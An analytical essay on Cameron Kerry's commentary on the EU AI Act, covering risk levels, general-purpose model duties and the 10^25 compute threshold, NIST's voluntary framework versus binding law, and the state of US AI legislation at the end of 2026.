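# Cameron Kerry on the EU AI Act and what it means for the United States

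## Kerry, the AI Act and the texts that carry his view

Cameron F. Kerry is an American lawyer, a former acting US Secretary of Commerce and a fellow of the Brookings Institution, a policy research institute in Washington. Since 2021 he has commented, alone and with co-authors, on the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the law in April 2021, and it came into force in August 2024. It was the first attempt to regulate AI across the whole economy with a single statute, so American policymakers have had to decide how much of it to copy and how much to resist. Kerry's writing is relevant to that decision, though he mostly mentions the Act in passing while discussing technical standards, US guidance or cooperation between governments.

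Kerry's career explains some of his sympathies. He joined the Obama administration in 2009 as general counsel of the Department of Commerce and later ran the department as acting secretary, according to his Brookings profile, *Cameron F. Kerry*. The department includes the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which in January 2023 published the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance on finding and managing the risks of AI. Kerry is open about the connection. In *NIST's AI Risk Management Framework plants a flag in the AI debate* (2023), he called the agency "a shining example of what government can do at its best", a view that may affect how he compares its framework with the EU's law. At Commerce he also led work on the administration's blueprint for consumer privacy, drafted legislation to implement it and discussed it with the EU. He moved to Brookings in December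 2013 and continued to argue for a federal privacy law, which by 2023 he was also proposing as a place to start regulating AI.

### How the AI Act works

The Act takes a risk-based approach, so a company's duties grow with the harm a use of AI could do. *The European Union AI Act*, by the Brookings researchers Meltzer and Tielemans (2022), sets out four levels of risk. The Act bans uses whose risk the EU considers unacceptable, such as social scoring, in which an authority rates people by their behaviour. High-risk uses, such as software that helps to decide who gets a loan, are legal but carry heavy duties. For limited-risk uses, the law mainly requires openness, so that people who talk to a chatbot, for example, know it is a machine. Everything else, such as a spam filter, counts as minimal risk, and the Act leaves it mostly alone. General-purpose AI models fit this scheme badly because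 they can do many different tasks and go into many products, which leaves no single use to classify. The EU's legislators eventually wrote separate duties for the companies that make them.

Most of the AI Act's obligations fall on the provider of a high-risk system, the firm that develops it and puts it on the market or into service. *Machines learn that Brussels writes the rules*, a commentary by Mark MacCarthy and Kenneth Propp that Brookings republished from the Lawfare blog, describes the provider's duties under the April 2021 proposal. The final law kept the main duties but changed some details.

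A company that sells software for scoring loan applicants, for example, must build it on relevant and representative data. (The proposal also required the data to be "free of errors and complete"; the final text requires this only as far as possible.) The company must write technical documentation that covers how the system works and how accurate it is. It must tell the bank that buys the software how accurate it is and when it could cause harm, and someone at the bank must be able to override a score or stop the system. The software must also withstand errors and attempts at tampering. Before the first sale, it must undergo a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets all these requirements. After the sale, the company must keep collecting data on how the system performs and correct any problems. If anyone modifies the system substantially, it needs a new assessment.

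For a loan-scoring system, and for most other "stand-alone" high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or education, the provider carries out this assessment itself, signs a declaration of conformity and puts a mark on the product. An outside body does it where the AI is a safety component of a product that already needs outside approval, such as a medical device. The 2021 proposal also required an independent assessor for facial identification. MacCarthy and Propp objected that self-assessment produces no audit report for the public or a regulator to review. Meltzer and Tielemans reported that Brando Benifei, one of the two members who led the European Parliament's work on the bill, doubted that self-assessment would protect consumers and fundamental rights, while the other, Dragoș Tudorache, worried about burdening companies with paperwork. An EU advisory committee wanted outside assessment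 for every high-risk system. Self-assessment nevertheless remains the rule for most stand-alone systems.

Providers are still supervised. National authorities can demand the documentation, and the source code if they need it, and can order a system off the market. Providers can also follow a harmonised standard, a European technical standard that spells out how to meet a requirement of the law. If a system meets the standard, the authorities presume that it complies with the requirement. Standards committees therefore write much of the Act's practical content, and Kerry has paid closest attention to this aspect of the law.

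The law took more than three years to pass. Under EU procedure, the Commission sends its proposal to the directly elected Parliament and to the Council, which is made up of national ministers, and each drafts its own amendments. The Council began publishing changes in November 2021, and Parliament's internal market and civil liberties committees produced a joint draft report in April 2022. Meltzer and Tielemans, writing that May, thought a compromise text could come before the end of the year, but it came a year later than that. By then OpenAI had released ChatGPT, and general-purpose models had become central to the debate.

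The Parliament, the Council and the Commission settled the text in trilogues, closed negotiations among the three institutions, which ran through 2023 according to Tech Policy Press. The last one began on 6 December and lasted three days, which the German Marshall Fund's *A Deal on the EU's AI Act* calls unprecedented. New America's *What Should U.S. Policymakers Know about the AI Act (So Far)?* describes the two disputes that remained by then: how to regulate generative AI and the large models beneath it, and whether to ban surveillance tools that member states wanted for their police, such as live face recognition. The negotiators announced a political agreement that Friday. Officials still had to turn it into a finished legal text, which circulated from January 2024. The Parliament approved the law in March and the Council in May.

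As of December 2026, the AI Act's bans, transparency rules and duties for general-purpose models are in effect, but its duties for high-risk systems are not. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Digital Omnibus, an amendment the EU completed in July 2026, delayed those duties by 16 months. The loan-scoring company above therefore has until December 2027 to comply with them.

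### The Forum for Cooperation on AI

Kerry followed much of this through the Forum for Cooperation on AI, which Brookings and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels research institute, set up in 2019. He leads it with Joshua Meltzer of Brookings, his co-author on the 2022 brief, and Andrea Renda of CEPS. The forum began as a transatlantic dialogue among Canada, the EU, the United Kingdom and the United States, and later added Australia, Japan and Singapore. In the twelve months from June 2020, it held eight roundtables at which officials from these seven governments met experts from companies, universities and civil society (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2021, *Strengthening international cooperation on AI*). By March 2024 it had held 21.

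The meetings follow the Chatham House rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. Some of the Forum's publications mix the authors' own analysis with summaries of what unnamed participants said. A remark in such a summary could come from a European official or an employee of an AI company, so it is not evidence of Kerry's view unless he repeats it elsewhere.

Companies that the Act regulates help fund the institutions behind the Forum. In the 2021 report, Brookings disclosed donations from Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google, IBM, Microsoft and Salesforce, among others, and CEPS listed Facebook, Google and Microsoft as donor members. The disclosure in the Forum's August 2026 article is shorter, naming Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft as general, unrestricted donors to Brookings. Both publications state that donations did not influence the findings, and nothing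 in the disclosures contradicts that. Still, all four companies in the 2026 list make general-purpose models, and readers considering Kerry's preference for flexible rules should know that these companies fund his employer. The funding is not a reason to reject an argument, which should be judged on its premises.

### What Kerry wrote, and with whom

Kerry comments on the Act mainly in three texts. He compares the EU's approach with the American one most directly in the NIST commentary of February 2023. He argued there that a binding law forces hard choices of wording and risks covering too much or too little, problems that voluntary guidance can largely avoid. He was writing about the proposed Act, ten months before negotiators reached a deal.

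In *How privacy legislation can help address AI*, published in July 2023, Kerry discussed the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, a bill that a House of Representatives committee had approved by 53 votes to 2 the year before. He suggested amendments that would make companies assess and disclose their use of algorithms in decisions about people. He mentioned the EU's Act once, in passing, alongside a California bill, as an example of legislators arguing over who, from developer to user, should be responsible for an AI system.

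*Small Yards, Big Tents*, Kerry's March 2024 report on international technical standards, contains his fullest remarks on the agreed text of the AI Act. He describes the high-risk category and the conformity assessment, and he urges the Commission to make sparing use of its power to write its own technical specifications when the standards committees fail to deliver. The negotiators had already narrowed that power.

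Kerry appears to have written less about the Act after that. In August 2024, the month it came into force, he published *The good, the not-so-good, and the ugly of the UN's blueprint*, which mentions European legislation only as one example of governance already under way. His July 2026 commentary, *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*, deals with American export policy. He seems to have written nothing devoted to the final law, and his comments on it are brief and scattered. His longest argument about binding rules concerns a draft that legislators later changed.

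The texts he co-wrote fill some of the gap. The 2021 report, which Kerry and Meltzer wrote with Renda, Alex Engler and Rosanna Fanni, presents the Commission's proposal as the first attempt at a comprehensive legislative scheme for AI. It also warns, about regulation in general, that firms selling across borders face higher costs when countries classify risk differently in their rules. In February 2024 Kerry, Meltzer, Renda and Andrew Wyckoff published *Should the UN govern global AI?*, which does not discuss the Act and notes only that some countries legislate while others rely on voluntary frameworks.

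The same four returned to the subject a year later in *Network architecture for global AI policy* (2025). They describe the Act as "governance entrepreneurship", a law meant primarily to create a single European market for AI systems and also to shape other countries' rules. They call NIST's framework the more flexible of the two. These few sentences in a long article are the closest thing to a judgement on the Act in force that carries Kerry's name.

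Two Forum articles from 2026 need more careful handling because each combines a background briefing, written by Kerry and his co-authors for participants, with an anonymous summary of the discussion that followed. *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026), a July article with seven authors including Kerry, reports a worry raised by participants that standards written for the Act may become a global benchmark through a process that organisations outside the EU find hard to influence. In the August article, which has five authors, the statement about the postponed high-risk duties appears in the briefing, so it can be attributed to Kerry and his co-authors. The same article's description of the first approved European AI standard as a "win" comes from participants.

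Kerry presumably accepted the claims about the Act in the texts he signed jointly, but he may not have written them and might have worded them differently alone. Renda, one of his co-signers, works at a Brussels institute and has also written on his own about the Act's influence abroad.

Two other Brookings publications, the only texts here that are entirely about the Act, are easy to credit to Kerry by mistake. The May 2022 policy brief draws on Forum discussions and the 2021 report, and it names Kerry as one of the Forum's leaders, but only Meltzer and Tielemans signed it. They thank Renda and Engler for comments and do not mention Kerry among those who helped. *Machines learn that Brussels writes the rules* is by MacCarthy and Propp, who call the proposal's risk-based structure sound but complain that it leaves the largest technology companies "virtually unscathed" and does little for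 the people whom algorithms sort and score. Kerry has not criticized the Act for doing too little in anything he has signed about it. He worries that it may reach too far or fix its terms too early.

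## Which AI the law should cover: risk levels, definitions and general-purpose models

In October 2021, six months after the Commission proposed the AI Act, Kerry and his co-authors accepted its risk-based approach in a report for the Forum for Cooperation on AI. They saw this approach as one the EU and the United States already shared. The proposed Act built on the EU's experience with other dangers to health and added risks to fundamental rights. They described it as targeted because it aimed at particular sectors and applications and left most AI alone. For the United States, they cited the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which had told federal agencies to decide which AI risks were acceptable before regulating, and the risk framework that NIST was then drafting.

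Kerry and colleagues also saw that the two sides were far apart on details, such as whether to count benefits. The Commission looked at whether a use endangered safety or rights. OMB wanted agencies to compare expected harm with expected benefit, and told them "it is not necessary to mitigate every foreseeable risk". Suppose software for reading X-rays misses some tumours, but fewer than radiologists do. An agency following OMB would count the extra tumours found as a benefit. Under the proposed Act, the software would still be high-risk, and its maker would have to meet all the requirements for that category. Kerry and colleagues did not choose between these approaches, though they noted that refusing to use a safe, well-established system could itself be irresponsible. They also saw little evidence for the common belief that Europe is always the more cautious side.

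Classifying AI by risk was another obstacle. In 2020 the Commission planned only two classes, high-risk and everything else. Its 2021 proposal had four levels, which answered some of the Commission's critics, and the authors thought these levels could serve as a model for international discussion. NIST was instead writing guidance that each organization could adapt to its own risks. Some dangers did not fit either approach well, such as the unplanned effects of different companies' algorithms interacting.

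Governments also had to decide who should assess an AI system. The developer knows how it works internally, but the deployer, the organization that uses it, often knows better what could go wrong in practice. Kerry and colleagues expected the answer to vary with the kind of assessment and national law.

Three of the report's fifteen recommendations deal with these gaps. One of them, R3, was for the seven governments to agree on a broad, technology-neutral definition of AI, meaning one not tied to any particular technique. The existing definitions varied a good deal. Canada's covered technology for tasks that would ordinarily need "biological brainpower", while the Commission's covered software built with any of the techniques listed in an annex. A definition limited to machine learning would cover the technique that worries regulators most, but it would age quickly, and companies could get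 around it by mixing methods. The report recommended building on the work of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. It described the Commission's draft as largely in line with the OECD's wording, which seems generous because a definition based on a list of techniques is not really technology-neutral.

In R4, Kerry and his co-authors recommended that the governments agree on the outline of a risk-based approach: which risks count, whether to sort systems into levels, and what assessment each level needs. They thought general agreement was possible soon but expected a shared classification to take longer. In R5, they proposed "redlines", a short common list of prohibited uses that could begin with social scoring by governments and expand later. They were less sure about the Commission's draft ban on manipulative AI, because many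 consumer products manipulate people a little without deserving a ban. The EU adopted its own list, and the final Act extended the ban on social scoring to private companies.

### Kerry's reading of the proposal

Writing alone in February 2023, Kerry described how the proposal had shrunk. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had initially promised legislation on the ethics of AI within her first 100 days. As officials gathered comments, they narrowed the plan to specific uses that could harm people's safety or rights. By Kerry's account, the Commission estimated that the regulation would cover only 5 to 15 percent of AI systems. He concluded that the Act was less "horizontal" than people claimed, and less so than NIST's framework, which any organization can apply to any AI.

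Whether he is right depends on what "horizontal" means. The Act is horizontal in that one law covers hiring, credit and policing, whereas the United States tends to have separate rules for each sector. Kerry was considering how much AI the law governs, and by that measure its main duties are narrow. The 2021 report had already warned against overstating the contrast, since both the EU and the United States were mixing general and sectoral rules.

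The estimate makes most sense as a forecast for high-risk systems, because the proposal's lighter transparency rules would also have covered many chatbots. It also depends on how AI is defined. If ordinary statistical software counts as AI, high-risk systems may make up a smaller share of all AI systems even as the number of regulated systems rises.

Kerry's more important point was about the boundary of the high-risk category. Systems inside it would face what he called "the full menu for conformity assessment", while others would face little or nothing, so companies and governments had good reason to fight over where the boundary was. He named two sticking points: the definition of AI, which determines what the law can cover, and general-purpose AI, "where the risk depends on how the AI is applied". Classing every general-purpose model as high-risk would burden harmless uses, but exempting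 the models might leave out the company best placed to fix a fault. The argument is sound as long as legislators have only one category of heavy duties to work with, but they could also write separate duties for general-purpose models, and eventually did.

### A recruiter's ranking tool

A staffing agency might train a general-purpose language model further on its past hiring files and use it to rank job applicants. Recruitment software is on the high-risk list in both the 2021 proposal and the 2024 law. In *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, Uuk (2026) also uses applicant screening to explain the proposal's principle of regulating the use and not the technology.

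*General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) divides the companies involved into foundation model providers, fine-tuners (who train a model further), integrators (who build it into a product) and deployers. The agency here fine-tunes, integrates and deploys the model itself. In the Act's terms, it is both the provider and the deployer of the ranking tool. The 2021 proposal called the deployer the "user".

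| | 2021 proposal | 2024 law |
|---|---|---|
| Company that trained the model | No specific duties; a recital asked suppliers of pre-trained models to cooperate | Must document the model, inform firms that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data |
| Agency as provider of the tool | All the high-risk duties, including the conformity assessment | Broadly the same duties, with information from the model company to help meet them |
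| Agency as deployer | Must follow the instructions, check the data it enters, monitor the tool and keep logs | Also must assign competent people to oversee the tool and tell applicants that it uses one |

Under the 2021 arrangement, the agency had to answer for the tool's accuracy and the quality of its data, but it could not inspect the text from which the model had learned. If the model had learned to associate engineers with men, the agency could test for the bias and try to offset it, but the company that had trained the model had no obligations to it under the Act. The 2024 law requires that company to explain the model's capabilities and limits to firms that build on it. The agency can also lodge a complaint against the company, as *The EU AI Act Newsletter #99* notes. Developers of open-source models do not have to supply this documentation unless the model poses systemic risk.

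Further training could in principle also make the agency the provider of a new general-purpose model. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, this happens only if the extra training uses more than about a third of the computing power that went into the original, which is far more than a staffing agency would use.

If the agency instead buys a finished ranking tool, the vendor is the provider and the agency has only a deployer's duties. If a recruiter pastes CVs into an ordinary chatbot to rank them, the agency may become a provider without having built anything, because the final law gives that role to anyone who uses a general-purpose system for a high-risk purpose. The equivalent rule in the 2021 proposal covered only systems that were already high-risk. Legislators also added an exemption for tools on the high-risk list that do only minor jobs, such as sorting files. It excludes systems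 that profile people, so a tool that ranks applicants on their personal records does not qualify.

Only the top row of the table applies for now. Perugini points out in *Europe's regulatory double bind* that the EU has postponed the duties for some uses of AI, including recruitment. The agency must already comply with EU law on data protection and discrimination, but the AI Act currently regulates the model its tool is built on, not the ranking of applicants. The Commission's 2021 proposal would have regulated the ranking but not the model.

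### How the negotiators settled the two disputes

The dispute over the definition proved easier to settle. The final Act drops the list of techniques and covers a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. The OECD adopted nearly the same sentence in November 2023, a month before the political deal. A recital in the Act excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. Still, on a strict reading even an elevator might count as an AI system, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *EU AI Act*, although the law's focus on a system's intended purpose should mean that most such systems avoid its heavy duties.

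This is close to what R3 recommended. In August 2024 Kerry credited the OECD with developing definitions "now incorporated into European Union law". He did not say whether the wording was good. Three years earlier, he and his co-authors had recommended the OECD's work as the starting point. Nothing shows that their recommendation caused the outcome, and the OECD had its own experts and direct links with the EU. Tanner and colleagues reported that participants in an April 2026 Forum dialogue described the OECD's principles and definition as among the closest things to a universal reference point.

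Lawmakers took much longer to decide how to treat general-purpose models. The Council raised the subject in November 2021, a year before ChatGPT's release, in a draft that left general-purpose systems outside the law unless someone supplied them for a regulated purpose. By December 2022 it had changed its position and wanted to apply some of the high-risk requirements to systems that could have high-risk uses, and to have the Commission work out the details later. Kerry's commentary appeared two months later. In June 2023 the Parliament proposed separate duties for developers of "foundation models", its term for large models that others build on.

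During the trilogues, negotiators considered dividing models into tiers, with stricter duties for the larger ones. In October, Google's *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023) warned against overlapping layers of obligations and asked negotiators to reject a proposed tier for general-purpose systems "at scale". Visser reported in *AI Act* (2023) that Germany, France and Italy stalled the talks a month later by asking to exempt foundation models from strict regulation. According to CEPA, a policy institute in Washington, the governments feared that heavy rules would hold back European developers such as Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha. DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association, made a broader economic case in its *Joint statement* (2023), noting that only 8 percent of European companies used AI. But Daniel Privitera, head of the AI research centre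 KIRA, told Visser that an exemption would harm Europe by letting American developers write their own rules, and he wanted strict duties for only the strongest models.

The compromise was near Kerry's position. The German Marshall Fund reported that after the first day of the final trilogue, negotiators had an agreement based on the computing power used to train a model. The final Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose models, which sets the basic duties shown in the table and adds further ones for models that pose "systemic risk". Smith, Stanley and colleagues (2024), in *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk*, describe these as a smaller group with high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines by comparison with the most advanced models. Providers of models in this group must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave,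 reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft and tampering.

Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb multiplies six by the model's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and by its training tokens (the pieces of text it learns from). For a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, this gives 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold. Doubling the parameters gives 1.8 × 10^25, and the provider must notify the Commission. The provider can still argue that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and it can change the threshold without new legislation.

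These rules have survived largely intact. They began to apply in August 2025, according to Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025), although models already on sale have until August 2027 to comply. From August 2026, the Commission can fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Fazlioglu writes in *Rewriting the rules of AI* that the Digital Omnibus left the law's overall structure and risk-based approach in place.

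The details are in a code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025) describes it as a way to help companies comply while standards bodies write the technical standards. The code's chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all general-purpose models, and its chapter on safety and security applies to those with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still meet the Act's duties. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show by other means that it complies.

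Kerry has said little about this outcome. In February 2025, Kerry and colleagues noted that the Act regulates general-purpose AI and that a large group of stakeholders was drafting the codes, with the Commission overseeing compliance. They did not discuss systemic risk or the 10^25 threshold.

Beyond this, we can only infer Kerry's views. His 2023 argument suggests that he would prefer the separate chapter to a rule that made every model high-risk. He would probably also like a code that experts can revise as they learn more. A fixed number in a statute looks like the sort of hard choice he warned about, but that objection is weaker because the Commission can change the number.

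### Does the risk lie in the use?

Kerry's claim that the risk of general-purpose AI depends on how people apply it fits the staffing agency. The agency could use the same model to write job advertisements with little harm, but bias in a ranking keeps people from getting jobs. The agency also chose the hiring files and decides how much to trust the ranking. A rule aimed only at the model would not address how the agency uses it or the choices the agency makes.

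Bruegel's *The European Union AI Act* (2024) explains that product-safety law suits products with a single purpose, whose risks someone can assess in advance. A general-purpose model has no single purpose, which is one reason to regulate the model as well. Another is that a few developers supply the models behind thousands of applications, according to Brookings' *Regulating general-purpose AI*. If one of those models has a fault, its developer can correct it once, while thousands of firms like the agency would each have to find it and work around it, usually with less information.

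A 2025 article by Kerry and colleagues supports this case. They wrote that it was hard to tell where between development and use a risk enters or becomes visible, because models have unknown abilities and can gain new ones after release. Their example was AI that predicts how proteins fold, which helps discover drugs but could also help make biological weapons. They still thought that the response to known problems such as discrimination would depend on how the AI is used. The article does not contradict what Kerry wrote in 2023, but it makes it hard to argue that only use matters.

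The best reply is Google's objection, made in its paper, that thresholds might not be good proxies for risk in such a young field. This is partly right. Training compute roughly measures what a model cost to make, but a small model can still rank applicants unfairly, and as training methods improve, developers can get the same dangerous ability from less computation. The Commission can designate smaller models or move the threshold, but only if it notices the problem in time. In *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) saw the Act as a shift towards acting before harm occurs, but had similar doubts about whether it was enforceable and would last. These are good reasons to treat the 10^25 threshold as a rough filter, but they do not show that developers should have no duties.

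American policy has also begun to single out models. Tanner and colleagues describe a June 2026 executive order that set up a classified process for designating "covered frontier models", whose developers can voluntarily give the government early access. The administration also directed Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to two named models, regardless of the intended use. In *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models*, Kerry (2026) criticized that decision because it could damage American exports, and asked for a more coherent and transparent policy.

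The use-based approach is weakest where the user means to do harm. The Act can hold the agency responsible for how it ranks people because the agency is easy to identify and find, and has a reason to obey the law. Someone who wants a model's help to break into a hospital's network will not carry out a conformity assessment, and the developer may be the only party a regulator can reach in time.

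## Binding law or voluntary frameworks: what Kerry recommended for the United States

Even when governments agree on which AI is risky, they must choose whether to require companies to address the risk or advise them on how to do so. The EU chose binding requirements. Kerry defended the American preference for voluntary guidance in his NIST commentary, which Brookings published in February 2023, about three weeks after NIST released its AI Risk Management Framework.

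NIST developed the framework publicly, releasing two drafts for comment and holding a series of workshops. The framework lists seven qualities of trustworthy AI, including safety, privacy and fairness, and groups the work of achieving them into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage.

The loan-scoring company described earlier could apply the framework's four functions. To govern, the company decides who answers for the software and how much risk it will accept. To map, it works out where banks will use the scores and who could lose from a wrong one. To measure, it tests how often the software turns down people who would have repaid, and whether that happens more to some groups than others. To manage, it acts on the results by retraining the software, restricting its use or withdrawing it. An online playbook suggests actions for each function, but NIST does not say what error rate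 is acceptable. The AI Act demands much of the same work, but an EU authority can order the software off the market, while NIST has no power over a company that ignores its advice.

### The argument of February 2023

Kerry's case for leaving the framework voluntary runs roughly as follows:

1. Societies and governments are only beginning to understand AI.
2. A binding law must fix its terms in precise words, which may cover too much or too little, or have effects that nobody intended.
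3. NIST can revise a voluntary framework more easily than legislators can revise a law, and each organisation can fit it to its own size, uses and risks.
4. So the framework's lack of legal force "could be considered a feature, not a drawback".

Kerry illustrated the first premise by comparing AI policy to a building being built while its architects are still designing it. For the second, he drew on the EU's disputes over the definition of AI and over general-purpose models.

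The conclusion also depends on enough organisations following advice they are free to ignore. Kerry conceded that flexibility "does not ensure adoption", and he used two earlier NIST frameworks to show when adoption happens.

The first was the Cybersecurity Framework of 2014. By Kerry's account, a large majority of US companies had applied it, as had the Bank of England, Siemens and Saudi Aramco, and it was available in 15 languages. The Securities and Exchange Commission used it as a benchmark for the firms it regulates. Before NIST wrote the framework, Kerry had thought it was too early for a broad federal cybersecurity mandate. By 2023 he believed that widespread adoption of standards and good practices had created "a consensus foundation for legislation". He cited the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, which would have required basic security measures.

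NIST's 2020 Privacy Framework had much less effect because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and California's privacy law were already in force, and many American companies had built compliance programmes around them. Kerry expected the AI framework to have more influence because neither the EU nor Canada had finished legislating.

Kerry wanted organisations to try out practices voluntarily first, so that legislators could later write the ones that worked into law. He did not argue that AI should stay free of binding rules.

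Still, the precedents don't fully support the conclusions he drew from them. Some of the Cybersecurity Framework's uptake was compulsory, since the federal government required its own agencies to use it and 20 states had done the same. The bill that the framework supposedly prepared the way for had expired with the previous Congress, six weeks before he wrote. The privacy case can even be read as evidence against him, because binding law came first and changed what companies did without a voluntary framework to prepare the ground. Although this order was unfortunate for NIST's document, it is hard to see why the people whose data those companies held should object to it.

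### Binding law for privacy

Five months later, Kerry was asking Congress for a binding privacy law. He admitted that he might seem to treat privacy legislation as the answer to every technology issue, since he had already recommended it for problems with competition and online content. But the privacy bill was further along than any AI bill, and he thought three parts of it would address harms from AI.

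The bill would have limited the collection and use of personal information to what was "necessary and proportionate" for a service or another listed purpose, which would restrain AI's ability to draw intrusive conclusions from personal data. It would also have banned discriminatory uses of that information, for example in hiring, housing or health care. Finally, it would have required companies to examine their algorithms. Those with at least $250 million in annual revenue and data on at least five million people or devices would have filed a yearly impact assessment with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency. Other companies would have filed a simpler evaluation of their algorithms' design.

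In this third part, Kerry also wanted companies to measure what their systems produce, both before and after putting them into use, and to tell the public which decisions they make with algorithms and what data they use. The FTC could then pursue a company for deception if its conduct departed from its public statement.

Kerry did not think privacy law could settle how to control machine learning as it grows more sophisticated, or how generative AI would affect disinformation and knowledge work. He wrote that people needed to learn much more about the systems before they could answer those questions.

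His amendments are also a small test of his second premise, because he ran into the drafting problems he had described in February. He found the bill's definition of an algorithm too broad and the word "consequential", which determined when a company had to assess an algorithm, too vague. The duty to evaluate a design fell on whoever "knowingly develops" an algorithm, which left out a bank that buys one. Kerry proposed to name the decisions that matter, such as those on housing and jobs, and to put the duty on any company that "employs" an algorithm. He also wanted to cover only algorithms that are "a controlling factor" in a decision, a phrase from a California bill. That last change might cover too little, since a bank could have a clerk approve every score and then deny that the score controlled the decision. Precise wording is as hard as he said, but he still thought the bill worth passing,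 which suggests that the difficulty of drafting is a poor reason by itself to wait.

Kerry wanted the statute to mention the NIST framework as guidance for the assessments, "though not a compliance safe harbor", so following it would not by itself protect a company from liability. Congress would set the duty, the FTC would enforce it, and NIST would keep the technical advice current. This arrangement would keep the flexibility he had praised in February and add a penalty.

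Kerry does not seem to have changed his mind since. In October 2025 he discussed the subject with Kevin Werbach on the podcast The Road to Accountable AI, in the episode *Cameron Kerry* (2025). According to the programme's summary, he called for oversight that adapts quickly but rests on clear baselines, and regretted that partisan disputes had stopped the 2022 privacy bill. He still hoped that experiments and shared good practice could guide the use of AI "even without sweeping laws".

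In July 2025, Kerry contributed to Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan* (2025), a collection of short pieces by different scholars. He wrote only about exports, so his piece is less relevant to the choice between binding law and voluntary frameworks than the title suggests. He thought that selling American AI abroad as a complete package, from chips to applications, would heighten other countries' fear of depending on the United States. It was another contributor, Landry Signé, who criticized the plan's neglect of accountability.

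### The EU postpones its high-risk duties

The best evidence on his warning about binding law comes from the AI Act itself. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025. Negotiators agreed on it on 7 May 2026, and it came into force on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have begun. It delayed the duties for stand-alone uses until December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, until August 2028. Tanner and colleagues, including Kerry, reported the delay in their August 2026 briefing but did not say whether it was wise.

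The delay supports Kerry's first premise better than his second. The EU postponed the duties largely because the technical standards that tell companies how to comply were not ready. Legislators had required accuracy and robustness before experts had agreed on how to measure them, which is the kind of trouble one would expect from legislating early. But the wording of the high-risk category, which had worried Kerry most, was not the main problem.

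Legislators can also adjust a binding law fairly fast. The Omnibus took eight months, whereas NIST took four years to publish the first update of its Cybersecurity Framework. The comparison is a little unfair to NIST, which planned to update its AI playbook twice a year and added a supplement on generative AI in July 2024, eighteen months after its AI framework came out. An organisation can also change how it applies voluntary guidance without waiting for anyone. Changing a law late also causes problems. Companies that had prepared for August 2026 spent money early for a deadline that moved, and may prepare less eagerly for the next one. People whom a lender's software wrongly turns down must wait another 16 months for the Act's protection, though voluntary guidance would not give them that protection at all.

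Because voluntary frameworks are easy to revise, an administration can also easily weaken them, a drawback Kerry did not discuss. The administration's 2025 plan called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI framework. Nicol Turner Lee, writing in the same Brookings collection as Kerry, objected that this would end NIST's work on such risks. A president can have the subject of discrimination dropped from guidance by instructing an agency, but would need Congress to remove protections against discrimination from a law like the AI Act.

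### American law at the end of 2026

If Kerry's sequence works, years of voluntary practice should by now be turning into legislation, and this has begun in the states. Baker McKenzie's *United States* describes a growing number of American orders, bills and laws that build on the NIST framework. Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, offered a defence to companies that followed the framework and corrected their own violations. Texas put a similar defence into a law that took effect in January 2026. Both states gave the framework something close to the protective role that Kerry had advised against.

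Other states have passed laws on particular uses of AI or on the largest developers. Free State Foundation (2026) counted 14 measures in 13 states in this year's legislative sessions by March, including limits in Indiana on how health insurers use AI. Since January, California has required the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York has passed a similar law that takes effect in 2027.

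Congress has done far less. In 2025 it passed a law against publishing intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones, but by early December 2026 it had passed neither a general AI law nor a comprehensive privacy law. The 2022 privacy bill never reached a full House vote. By July 2024 its successor was "seemingly squashed," according to Miller (2024) in *Transcript*.

Much of the federal debate has been about preemption, or whether a federal law should override state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to the Center for American Progress, which opposes such moratoriums. President Trump then tried other means. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) describes an executive order directing agencies to challenge state laws, along with direct pressure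 on Republicans in Florida and Utah. The law firm Proskauer reports that in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to enact the administration's legislative framework by the end of the year.

The most developed proposal is the Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in draft in June. It would preempt state laws for three years and write existing federal AI programmes into law, according to Kelley (2026) in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework yet proposed for the safety of the most advanced models, but thought its preemption of state laws would make it do more harm than good. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, argued that overriding state laws will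 require a bipartisan deal. The November elections have not made such a deal easy. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, points out that members of the new Congress want stricter rules, but any bill must survive a veto by a president who prefers light regulation.

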